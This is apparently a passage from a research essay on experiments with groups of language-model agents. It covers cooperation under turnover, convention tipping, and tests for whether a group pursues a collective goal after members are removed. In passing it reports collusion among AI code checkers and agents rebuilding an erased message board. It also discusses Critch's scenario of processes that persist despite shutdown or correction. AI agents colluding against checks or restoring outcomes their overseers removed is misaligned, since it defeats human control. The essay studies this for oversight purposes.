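Some experiments keep the successful agents and replace the rest. This makes turnover more like evolution but makes the results harder to interpret. The best-known example with language models is *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* by Vallinder and Hughes (2024). Twelve agents, each starting with 10 units of a resource, played a donation game for 12 rounds. In each round a donor chose how much to give, and the recipient received twice that amount. Donors could see how generous the recipient had recently been, but they never met the same partner again, so generosity could benefit a donor only through reputation.

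After each game, the six richest agents stayed. Six newcomers read the survivors' strategies and scores, wrote their own strategies and joined the next game. Each run lasted ten generations, with five runs for each of three models, all now old. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet became reliably more cooperative on average. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little overall, though cooperation rose and then collapsed in some runs. Cooperation declined in all five GPT-4o runs.

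Letting donors pay to punish others widened the gap. The Claude groups ended up somewhat richer, though they punished in only 0.06% of encounters, while Gemini agents punished in 14.29% and ended up much poorer.

Even Claude's groups failed to build cooperation in two of five runs. In those two runs, first-generation agents gave away an average of 44% and 47% of their resources, compared with 50% to 54% in the three successful runs. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group may need a minimum of initial generosity, much as the norm in the copying model needs a minimum share. But with only five runs, the two least generous would be the two failures one time in ten by chance alone.

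The experiment also cannot show why cooperation grew. Generous agents may have become richer and therefore stayed. Newcomers may have learned from the survivors' advice. Claude may also tend to make any strategy a little more generous when rewriting it, since Vallinder and Hughes noticed that Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors. The rules also did not ensure that every founder left, because an agent that stayed among the richest six could remain throughout.

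In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had twenty Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents answer arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their instructions, and had no memory, feedback or knowledge of how the market paid them. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with one that had a rewritten copy of a successful agent's instructions. One market fined agents for wrong answers, and three in a row would bankrupt a new agent. Another charged for every output token but did not penalise errors. The researchers also added the missing control, a neutral version in which they removed two agents at random each round and copied the instructions of random survivors.

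| Who was replaced | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy in round 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents bankrupted by wrong answers | 37% | 94% |
| Agents bankrupted by long outputs | 37% | 10% |
| Two random agents each round | 38% | 67% |

Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% with the market, but it also rose in the neutral version, where agents were replaced at random, so the market may not explain the whole increase. The rise under random replacement was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it was large enough to suggest that rewriting the instructions tended to make agents more careful. The final gap between the two versions, 94% versus 67%, was significant and is better evidence of the effect of selection.

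In the market that charged for length, accuracy fell sharply even though nothing rewarded wrong answers. Agents that wrote less were cheaper to run but made more mistakes. In eight of the ten runs, all the agents present at the end descended from a single founder.

This kind of selection could easily be mistaken for a group pursuing a goal. If an experimenter added careless agents to the market that fined errors, those agents would soon go bankrupt and accuracy would probably recover, even though no agent in the market could know that it had fallen.

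### Conventions and committed minorities

A group can also lose a convention while keeping most of its members. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied this in 2025 with the naming game, in which randomly paired agents each pick a label and score if they match. *Indirect tipping* (2026) describes a version in which agents remember only their last three interactions and all matches score the same. An agent has a reason to match its current partner but is not told to make the whole population agree.

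Populations of language models reached shared conventions. According to *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), Ashery and colleagues also found that groups came to favour particular labels even though individual agents had shown no such bias. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that a committed minority could overturn an established convention. Committed agents play by the same rules as the others but never change their label, so agents using the established label fail to match them unless they switch.

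These experiments do not test turnover. In *Indirect tipping*, for example, the committed group stays the same throughout a trial. But they do suggest how turnover might end a tradition, if some newcomers refuse to learn it. In the copying model, the norm dies out if more than one newcomer in nine never adopts it, even with perfect copying. With a copying fidelity of 0.9, slightly more than 1% of newcomers is enough. Real groups could be much more robust, because members can correct or exclude a newcomer who does not conform.

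Critics argued that the conventions reflect the models' training data, so it is trivial that agents keep choosing a particular word. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the aim was to study how a population behaves in a standard setting, and that a word two agents first agree on can hinder wider agreement. That is a fair defence of research on how conventions spread, but the objection is harder to dismiss in a turnover experiment, where copies of one model may bring back the same word because they share the same defaults. Collective bias creates a similar problem, since a fresh group might develop it too.

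### Separating the carriers

A behaviour can pass from old members to new ones through teaching, written records or selection. Each route has a control that removes it, and several of these experiments used at least one of these controls.

| What carries the behaviour | How to remove it | Experiments without it |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching or example from members who remain | Replace everyone at once, so that old and new members never meet | Liu; Du and colleagues |
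| Written records and shared files | Give newcomers no notes and a clean workspace | Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan; Cogswell and colleagues; the teams without inherited rules in Du and colleagues |
| Selection of which agents survive | Remove members at random or by age | Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan; Cogswell and colleagues, in two of three versions; Pilgrim and colleagues, in the neutral version |

Vallinder and Hughes did not remove written advice, earlier members or selection for success from their experiment. Newcomers read advice written by agents that had stayed in the group because they were successful.

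No one seems to have yet run a direct equivalent, using language models, of Jacobs and Campbell's experiment, in which researchers plant a habit in a group and replace its members one by one until the habit fades. The naming game would suit this well. An experimenter could establish a label that fresh groups rarely choose, then replace the agents one by one in random order, with no shared files. A second run, resumed from the same saved history, would replace all the agents at once. If the label survived gradual turnover but not full replacement, newcomers must have learned it from the agents that remained.

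The experiment would have to continue well after the last founder left, because most members at that point would have learned directly from founders, as the people in Jacobs and Campbell's groups had when the last stooge left. Every member would then have to be replaced once more before the group consisted entirely of agents that had never met a founder.

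## When the outcome recovers or collapses, what has been shown?

When a group's habit persists after all its founding members have been replaced, or a price recovers after one seller is removed, the group can appear to have that outcome as a goal. This impression rests on an argument older than AI, that a system is directed at an end if it reaches that end by different means after varied disturbances. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, give the example of a homing torpedo. It finds the target ship whether it starts from the south or the west, and if the noise of passing whales draws it off course, it turns back once they have gone.

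The philosopher Richard Braithwaite proposed in 1953 that the mark of goal-directed behaviour is plasticity, meaning that a system moves towards its goal in a variety of circumstances. Ernest Nagel's account, published in 1961 and later revised, combines plasticity with persistence, which is the ability to adjust, within limits, when something threatens to keep the system from its goal.

Most removal and replacement experiments test only persistence, because the group starts from one state and undergoes one disturbance. To test plasticity, an experimenter could start copies of a group of pricing agents from high, low and widely scattered prices, then check whether they all reach the same level through different price changes.

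Lee and McShea treat persistence and plasticity as matters of degree, and measured them in bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and in a person following a heat gradient. Their persistence score is how much more likely than chance the subject is to move towards the goal after a disturbance. Their plasticity score reflects how much longer the path becomes as the starting point gets farther away, compared with the path of a perfectly directed mover. Reaching the goal is not enough to show that the subject was directed towards it, because even a random walk in one or two dimensions eventually reaches any given point unless something blocks it. Similarly, a group that tries prices at random will eventually return to its old price.

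### Marbles, pendulums and kidneys

A marble in a bowl passes both tests, since it reaches the bottom from any side and rolls back if pushed away. A pendulum coming to rest does much the same. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem, because systems that nobody thinks have goals still return to a steady state. Nagel accepted that the label "goal-directed" would be useless if it covered all such systems, since it would then apply to almost every process.

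Nagel tried to solve this problem by requiring the variables governing the system to be independent of one another. Bedau considers several versions of this requirement and finds a counterexample to each.

Requiring at least two independent variables to govern the system excludes the marble and the simple pendulum, but it admits a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. Requiring two independent restoring forces excludes the rubber band but admits a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath, since gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back. If the forces must also be coordinated, the magnetic pendulum is excluded, but so is a real biological example, the regulation of water in mammals' blood. The kidneys remove water and the muscles release it, which keeps the blood at about 90% water, but each responds only to the blood and not to the other.

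Nagel later proposed that the balance must come from the system's own structure, and not just from the laws of nature. A steam engine's governor meets this condition, because it holds the speed steady only while it is connected to the engine. But so does a marble in a bowl, which stops returning to the centre if someone smashes the bowl.

The magnetic pendulum is the closest of these to a group of AI agents. Suppose a reward and a shared model default both push sellers towards the same price. If the experimenter removes the reward, the default brings the price back. If the experimenter instead swaps in a model without the default, the reward brings it back. The price recovers from two quite different interventions because it has two independent causes, and nothing in the group needs to be aiming at it.

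Bedau traces the whole difficulty to the attempt to define goals without reference to value. This is a problem for experimenters, because a log of messages and prices is purely descriptive. Lee and McShea set no score above which a system counts as goal-directed, and they warn that their scores alone can't settle the question.

Obstacles are more practical for experimenters to work with. *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* treats going around them as a hallmark of intelligent behaviour, because it can mean moving away from a goal in the short term to get closer in the long term. A marble can't do this. If there is a ridge between the marble and the lowest point of the bowl, the marble settles behind the ridge. For a pricing group, the ridge would be a rule change that forces sellers to accept several rounds of losses before they can restore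 the old price. Shaking the bowl may also carry the marble over the ridge, so the experimenter has to know how often groups would get past the obstacle by trying things at random.

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, also require an action to start in relation to a goal and to end appropriately, for example because the agent recognises that it has succeeded or has good reason to give up. They are writing about the bodily movements of living things, but the requirement about endings suggests a simple test for groups. The experimenter can restore the outcome for the agents and see whether they stop working for it. If the software itself puts prices back up, sellers who were signalling to raise them no longer need to, whereas sellers who signal out of habit will probably carry on.

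### Six rival explanations

A group can recover for at least six reasons that do not involve a collective goal. Each would restore the outcome after a single knockout or replacement, so the experimenter needs a further intervention that should produce different results under the rival explanation and under collective goal pursuit.

| Why the outcome came back | Further intervention | What this explanation predicts | What collective goal pursuit predicts |
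|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in failover: software or instructions reassign the work | Create an obstacle that the routine does not cover | The outcome stays down | The group finds another route |
| Spare capacity: members had room for more work | Fill everyone's time with other tasks, then remove a member | The outcome suffers as much as the other tasks | Members let other tasks slip to protect the outcome |
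| Shared model defaults: any copy would act this way | Change the task so that the default no longer produces the outcome | Agents keep the behaviour and lose the outcome | Agents change the behaviour and keep the outcome |
| Standing incentive: each member gains from the behaviour | Make the behaviour costly for each member | The outcome fades | Members keep restoring the outcome at their own expense |
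| Stored memory: notes or transcripts preserve the old method | Leave the record alone, but make the recorded method fail | Agents repeat the method without success | Agents work out a new method |
| One remaining member holds the goal alone | Move each member, with its memory, into a separate fresh group | One of them brings the outcome back | No single member can do so |

What the failover test can show depends on how broad the routine is. MA-Mesh, for example, restored its teams by starting a new agent for each lost role, a narrow routine that an experimenter can easily get around. But if a user tells every agent to find another way whenever something blocks the task, that instruction covers almost any obstacle. Success then shows that the agents follow instructions well in pursuit of a goal that belongs to the user.

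In the incentive test, the hypothesis has to state precisely which outcome the group is pursuing. A group whose real goal was the reward would abandon its high prices as soon as they stopped earning it, and an experimenter who had named the prices as the goal would wrongly conclude that the group had no goal. Habit can also keep a behaviour going for a while after the incentive ends, as it did in Cahyono's colluding pairs. The experimenter should therefore replace a member after removing the incentive and check whether the group gets the newcomer to adopt the behaviour.

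The tests for defaults and memory both separate agents' usual behaviour from its usual outcome. As long as the behaviour still produces that outcome, no one can tell which of the two the agents are preserving. Suppose several agents always write their results to a folder called "shared", where an orchestrator reads them. The experimenter could make the orchestrator read a different folder. Agents with only a habit would keep using the old folder, while agents trying to pass on their results would look for the new one.

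Moving members into fresh groups may show that several of them can each restore the outcome on their own. Each of those members then holds the goal individually, and the recovery doesn't require a group-level goal. The experiment also needs control groups that receive an ordinary newcomer, because the outcome might appear in a fresh group anyway. This test would be useful for the agents that rebuilt OpenAI's erased message board, because a single determined agent could have rebuilt it.

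The environment's rules might also produce the outcome with little help from the members, as with the random traders whose market stayed efficient. Experimenters can test for this by replacing every member with an agent that has no goal.

Passing one of these tests excludes only one explanation, and explanations can combine. A group with a generous reward and plenty of stored notes may adapt when its recorded method fails, because the reward gives each agent a reason to look for another method. The group would then pass the memory test without having a collective goal. Ideally, the experimenter would run all the tests on copies of the same saved history, including some tests that make two changes at once.

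### Weighing a recovery as evidence

How much a result supports a hypothesis depends on how strongly the hypothesis predicted it, compared with the alternatives. Let $G$ be the hypothesis that the group pursues the outcome, $F$ the hypothesis that it has a failover routine, and $E$ the result. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{P(G\mid E)}{P(F\mid E)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(F)} \times \frac{P(E\mid G)}{P(E\mid F)}$$

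The ratio on the left compares the two hypotheses after the experiment. The first ratio on the right compares them before it, and the last ratio is the strength of the evidence.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a group would recover from a knockout with probability 0.9 whether it had a goal or only a failover routine. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so recovery favours neither explanation. Now suppose the group meets an obstacle that no one planned for, which it would overcome with probability 0.6 if it had a goal and 0.1 if it had only a failover routine. Success then favours the goal by six to one, but someone who had thought the failover routine 20 times as likely beforehand would still think it more than three times as likely.

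A ratio of six to one compares only two hypotheses. A member who holds the goal alone might get around the obstacle just as well as a whole group. The next table adds that possibility, again with invented numbers.

| Explanation | Probability at the start | Chance of recovering from the knockout | Probability after the recovery | Chance of overcoming the obstacle | Probability after overcoming it |
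|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group pursues the outcome | 5% | 0.9 | 5% | 0.6 | 12% |
| Failover routine | 70% | 0.9 | 70% | 0.1 | 28% |
| One member holds the goal | 25% | 0.9 | 25% | 0.6 | 60% |

As intended, the obstacle made the failover routine a less likely explanation, lowering its probability from 70% to 28%. But most of that probability went to the single-member explanation, which was already more likely than the group explanation. Only a test that distinguishes these two, such as moving the member into a fresh group, can change their relative probability.

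Repeating a success may add less evidence than one would expect. Suppose the 0.1 means that one failover routine in ten can handle any obstacle of a certain kind, while the others can handle none. A group with a failover routine then has a 10% chance of overcoming one such obstacle and the same chance of overcoming two. If a group with a goal has an independent 60% chance each time, it has a 36% chance of overcoming both. Two successes therefore favor a goal by only 3.6 to one, compared with 6 to one after a single success. The experimenter would learn more from an obstacle of a different kind.

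In a real experiment, the probabilities should be measured. Researchers could run some groups with an explicit shared goal but no failover routine, and others with the routine but no such goal, then count how often each kind overcomes the obstacle. Guesses could easily be wrong for language models, because their training data describes many workarounds and may cover an obstacle that the people who wrote the instructions didn't foresee. If so, ordinary agents may overcome it far more often than 10% of the time.

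Jørgensen and colleagues mention a more formal method of the same kind, which Orseau and colleagues proposed in 2018. It uses Bayesian inference to estimate how far a system behaves like a goal-directed agent.

### Does a goal need someone to hold it?

If no member wants the outcome, where is the goal? This question came up in the comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, in which Critch describes automated companies that gradually squeeze out human control. Critch says each company's objective could loosely be described as maximising production.

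The AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano objected. Kosoy thought the story described AI systems failing their individual owners in the usual way, so it did not reveal a new kind of problem. Christiano asked why a company would try to maximise production if its AI systems served its shareholders, and how such a goal could be implemented if none of the agents cared about it. Competition only requires companies to produce, not to value production above everything else. Christiano argued that if something did value production for its own sake, either an individual AI system had gone wrong or a new goal-pursuing process had formed across several of them. He said Critch had not explained what such a process would be like or how it would arise.

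Critch answers that competitive pressure acts as the control loop that keeps the process going. In the comments, Critch gives the example of a company whose board meets regularly to keep its automated chief executive in line with the board's wishes. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to act without them. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, so competitive pressure, which isn't an agent, brings about a result that nobody wanted.

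Christiano accepted that competition leads companies to produce and invest a lot, but doubted that it would quickly push out other values. Christiano estimated that if owners save 99% of their income on average and one owner saves 95%, that owner's share of the world's wealth falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. The loss is smaller if wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate. The owner then keeps about 69% of the original share, since $10{,}000^{\,0.95/0.99-1} \approx 0.69$. Critch replied that advantages too small to alarm regulators can still add up, and that rivals will copy whatever works.

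Christiano's question is a good one for anyone who claims that a group has a goal, but Critch can answer it without making that claim. A control loop explains why the outcome returns, just as the shape of a bowl explains why a marble rolls back to the bottom. The strength of the pressure is still disputed, and experimenters can measure it in a small market by weakening the pressure in stages.

Experimenters can also vary competitive pressure and membership separately. If the pressure maintains the outcome, reducing the pressure should weaken the outcome even when all the members stay. If the members maintain it, replacing them should weaken it even when the pressure stays the same. Collusion among Cahyono's code checkers depended on both, since after one agent was replaced, it returned only while the reward was on.

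### A goal that no member has

Jørgensen and colleagues partly answer Christiano with an example. Some learning programs have two parts, an actor that chooses an action and a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's score is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, whatever reward that action really brings. The critic's score depends only on accuracy, so it scores as well for correctly predicting a bad outcome as a good one. Neither part is trying to obtain the real reward, but together they choose the action that brings the most of it.

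Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a model with a single agent seeking the real reward correctly predicts what the actor and critic do together, including when someone intervenes. By their definition, the pair is therefore a collective agent with a goal that neither part has. The goal is still implemented somewhere, as Christiano thought it must be. The real reward corrects the critic and the critic guides the actor, so breaking either link would end the pursuit of that reward.

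They also prove that a group can't be an agent, except in the trivial sense in which anything can, if two conditions hold. The first is that each member's decision rule stays the same however the other rules in the system change, including the rules that determine what that member's actions lead to. The second is that the group-level model preserves all the information on which the group's decision depends.

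A simple failover routine is a fixed rule of this kind, because it reassigns a silent worker's job whether or not that helps. If an experimenter made every reassignment destroy the work already done, the routine would keep reassigning, but a group that had the goal of finishing the work would learn to wait for the silent worker. Many experiments only change the situation a group faces, by removing an agent or a message. Changing what the group's usual response achieves is a better test of whether the group has a goal.

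Language models make this result harder to apply. Their parameters do not normally change during a run, so in one sense each agent has a fixed rule. But an agent may stop using reassignment after reading that it now destroys work. Whether this counts as a new rule or as the old rule with new information depends on how the experimenter models the group.

The definition also makes collective agency a matter of degree. In the simulation of countries voting on pollution, which had five countries and 1,000 citizens, the single-agent model cut prediction error by 95% under a voting scheme called Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, an even larger reduction than under median voting. However, the comparison is with a baseline that assumes no effect, which is easy to beat. Jørgensen and colleagues also trained a neural network to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in a country's goal, and a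 flexible translation can improve the fit of such a model. They present the study as a proof of concept and did not test groups of language models.

An experiment on AI agents would do better to compare the single-agent model with models based on the rival explanations. One might predict each agent's behaviour from its own reward, and another might predict that the group will follow its failover routine. Each model would have to predict the results of interventions that were not used to build it. If the single-agent model predicted best, that would be good evidence that the group pursues a collective goal. If the model based on individual rewards did equally well, the collective goal would add nothing to the explanation, although it might still be a convenient summary.

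By this definition, a standing incentive and a collective goal can both be present. Jørgensen and colleagues say that a market of buyers and sellers might count as a collective agent even though its members want different things. Incentives may make such a group behave like one agent, so they are not necessarily evidence against collective agency. The test is whether one goal still predicts the group's behaviour when the individual incentives change.

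In their appendix, whether a group qualifies as an agent can depend on how rationality is defined. In some cases, a group fails to qualify if a rational agent is one that responds as well as possible to what others are doing, but qualifies under another definition. One alternative they define is an agent that moves first and expects the others to adapt. Researchers therefore have to choose both the definition of rationality and the outcome in advance.

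### When the outcome collapses

A goal-directed system can have a part that it can't replace, so a collapse doesn't prove that the group had no goal. A torpedo that loses its rudder will miss the ship, although it was pursuing the ship until then. Similarly, a team in which only the orchestrator can submit answers will fail if the orchestrator is removed, even if the team had a goal.

A system can pursue something it has no chance of reaching. Lee and McShea recall the philosopher Israel Scheffler's 1959 objection that people have searched for the philosopher's stone and the Holy Grail, which do not exist. Experimenters should therefore measure effort as well as success. After the orchestrator is removed, the workers might continue to collect results, look for a way to submit them and ask one another who can do it. If they do this more than a fresh group without an orchestrator does, they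 probably still have the goal, even though they have lost the means to reach it.

The experimenter can then restore the missing ability without restoring the orchestrator, for example by giving one worker permission to submit answers. A group that had kept its aim should start using the permission quickly. If the group doesn't use it, the orchestrator may have supplied the aim as well as the ability.

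This allowance for irreplaceable parts could excuse any failure, because someone who believes the group has the goal can always say afterwards that the missing agent was essential. Before the experiment, the experimenter should list the irreplaceable agents, based on the tools, permissions and information that only they have. If the group collapses after losing an agent that was not on the list, that is evidence against the group having the goal.

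An intervention sometimes causes damage unrelated to the outcome. Removing an agent may crash the program, or cutting a channel may fill the other agents' memories with error notices. Measuring performance on an unrelated task helps to detect this damage, as measuring general progress did in the survival game.

A run may also end before the group has had time to recover. Suppose, as an illustration, that a group has a 10% chance of finding a new route in each round. The chance that it has found one by round $t$ is

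$$1 - 0.9^{t}$$

Of these groups, 41% will have recovered after five rounds and 88% after twenty. An experimenter who stops after five rounds will record a collapse in the other 59%, although nearly all of them would have recovered eventually. Lu and colleagues gave their communicating teams at most five rounds per task, and Cahyono followed each pair for about five episodes.

The drawback of waiting longer is that a fresh group may also develop the behaviour. The time the group originally took to develop it is a reasonable guide to how long to wait. The experimenter should also report when each group recovered, not only whether it had recovered by the end.

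Failure is also weaker evidence when runs are short. In the earlier illustration, a group with a goal fails to overcome the unforeseen obstacle with probability 0.4, and a group with a failover routine fails with probability 0.9. Failure therefore counts 2.25 to one against a goal, much less than the six to one that success would count in favour. If a short run halves both groups' chances of success, they fail with probabilities 0.7 and 0.95, and failure counts only about 1.4 to one against a goal.

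A group might also give up for a good reason, such as an obstacle that makes the outcome take more effort than it is worth to the group. Barandiaran and Rama include coherent abandonment among the ways in which goal-directed behaviour can end, so a group that stops may still have had a goal. The experimenter can test for this by reducing the effort again. Agents that had lost the behaviour altogether would have to relearn it at about the speed of a new group, while agents that had only given up should resume it sooner. Stored memory could also speed this up, so the test works best if the old method no longer succeeds and the group has to find another.

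### Stopping an outcome that recovers

Recovery shows that changing that member, in those conditions and over that length of time, was not enough to stop the outcome. If the outcome is harmful, this is important to know. It is true whether or not the group is an agent, and whether a goal, a duplicate agent or a reward brought the outcome back.

The result applies only to the member that the experimenter changed. A team may recover from losing any of its workers and still fail without its orchestrator. The experimenter has to change each member in turn before concluding that no single change will suffice.

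In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch expects some dangerous processes to continue even if people shut down or correct a particular AI system. Changing one system might even be harder than changing the structure around it. For example, the easiest way to keep one person away from a restaurant is sometimes to persuade their whole group to go somewhere else. Critch still considers it valuable, and arguably necessary, both to give each system better preferences and to reduce the competitive pressure on all of them.

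Someone who wants to stop the outcome therefore needs to know what is restoring it, which may matter more than whether the group counts as an agent. If the cause is a reward or a shared file, the operator can change the reward or clear the file. More than one change may be necessary, as with Cahyono's code checkers.

Agency does matter for what happens after the fix. If a failover routine was restoring the outcome, switching it off should be enough, because nothing will look for a substitute. But a group that pursues the outcome may find a route that nobody has tested, so the operator should keep measuring the outcome itself, not just the blocked route.
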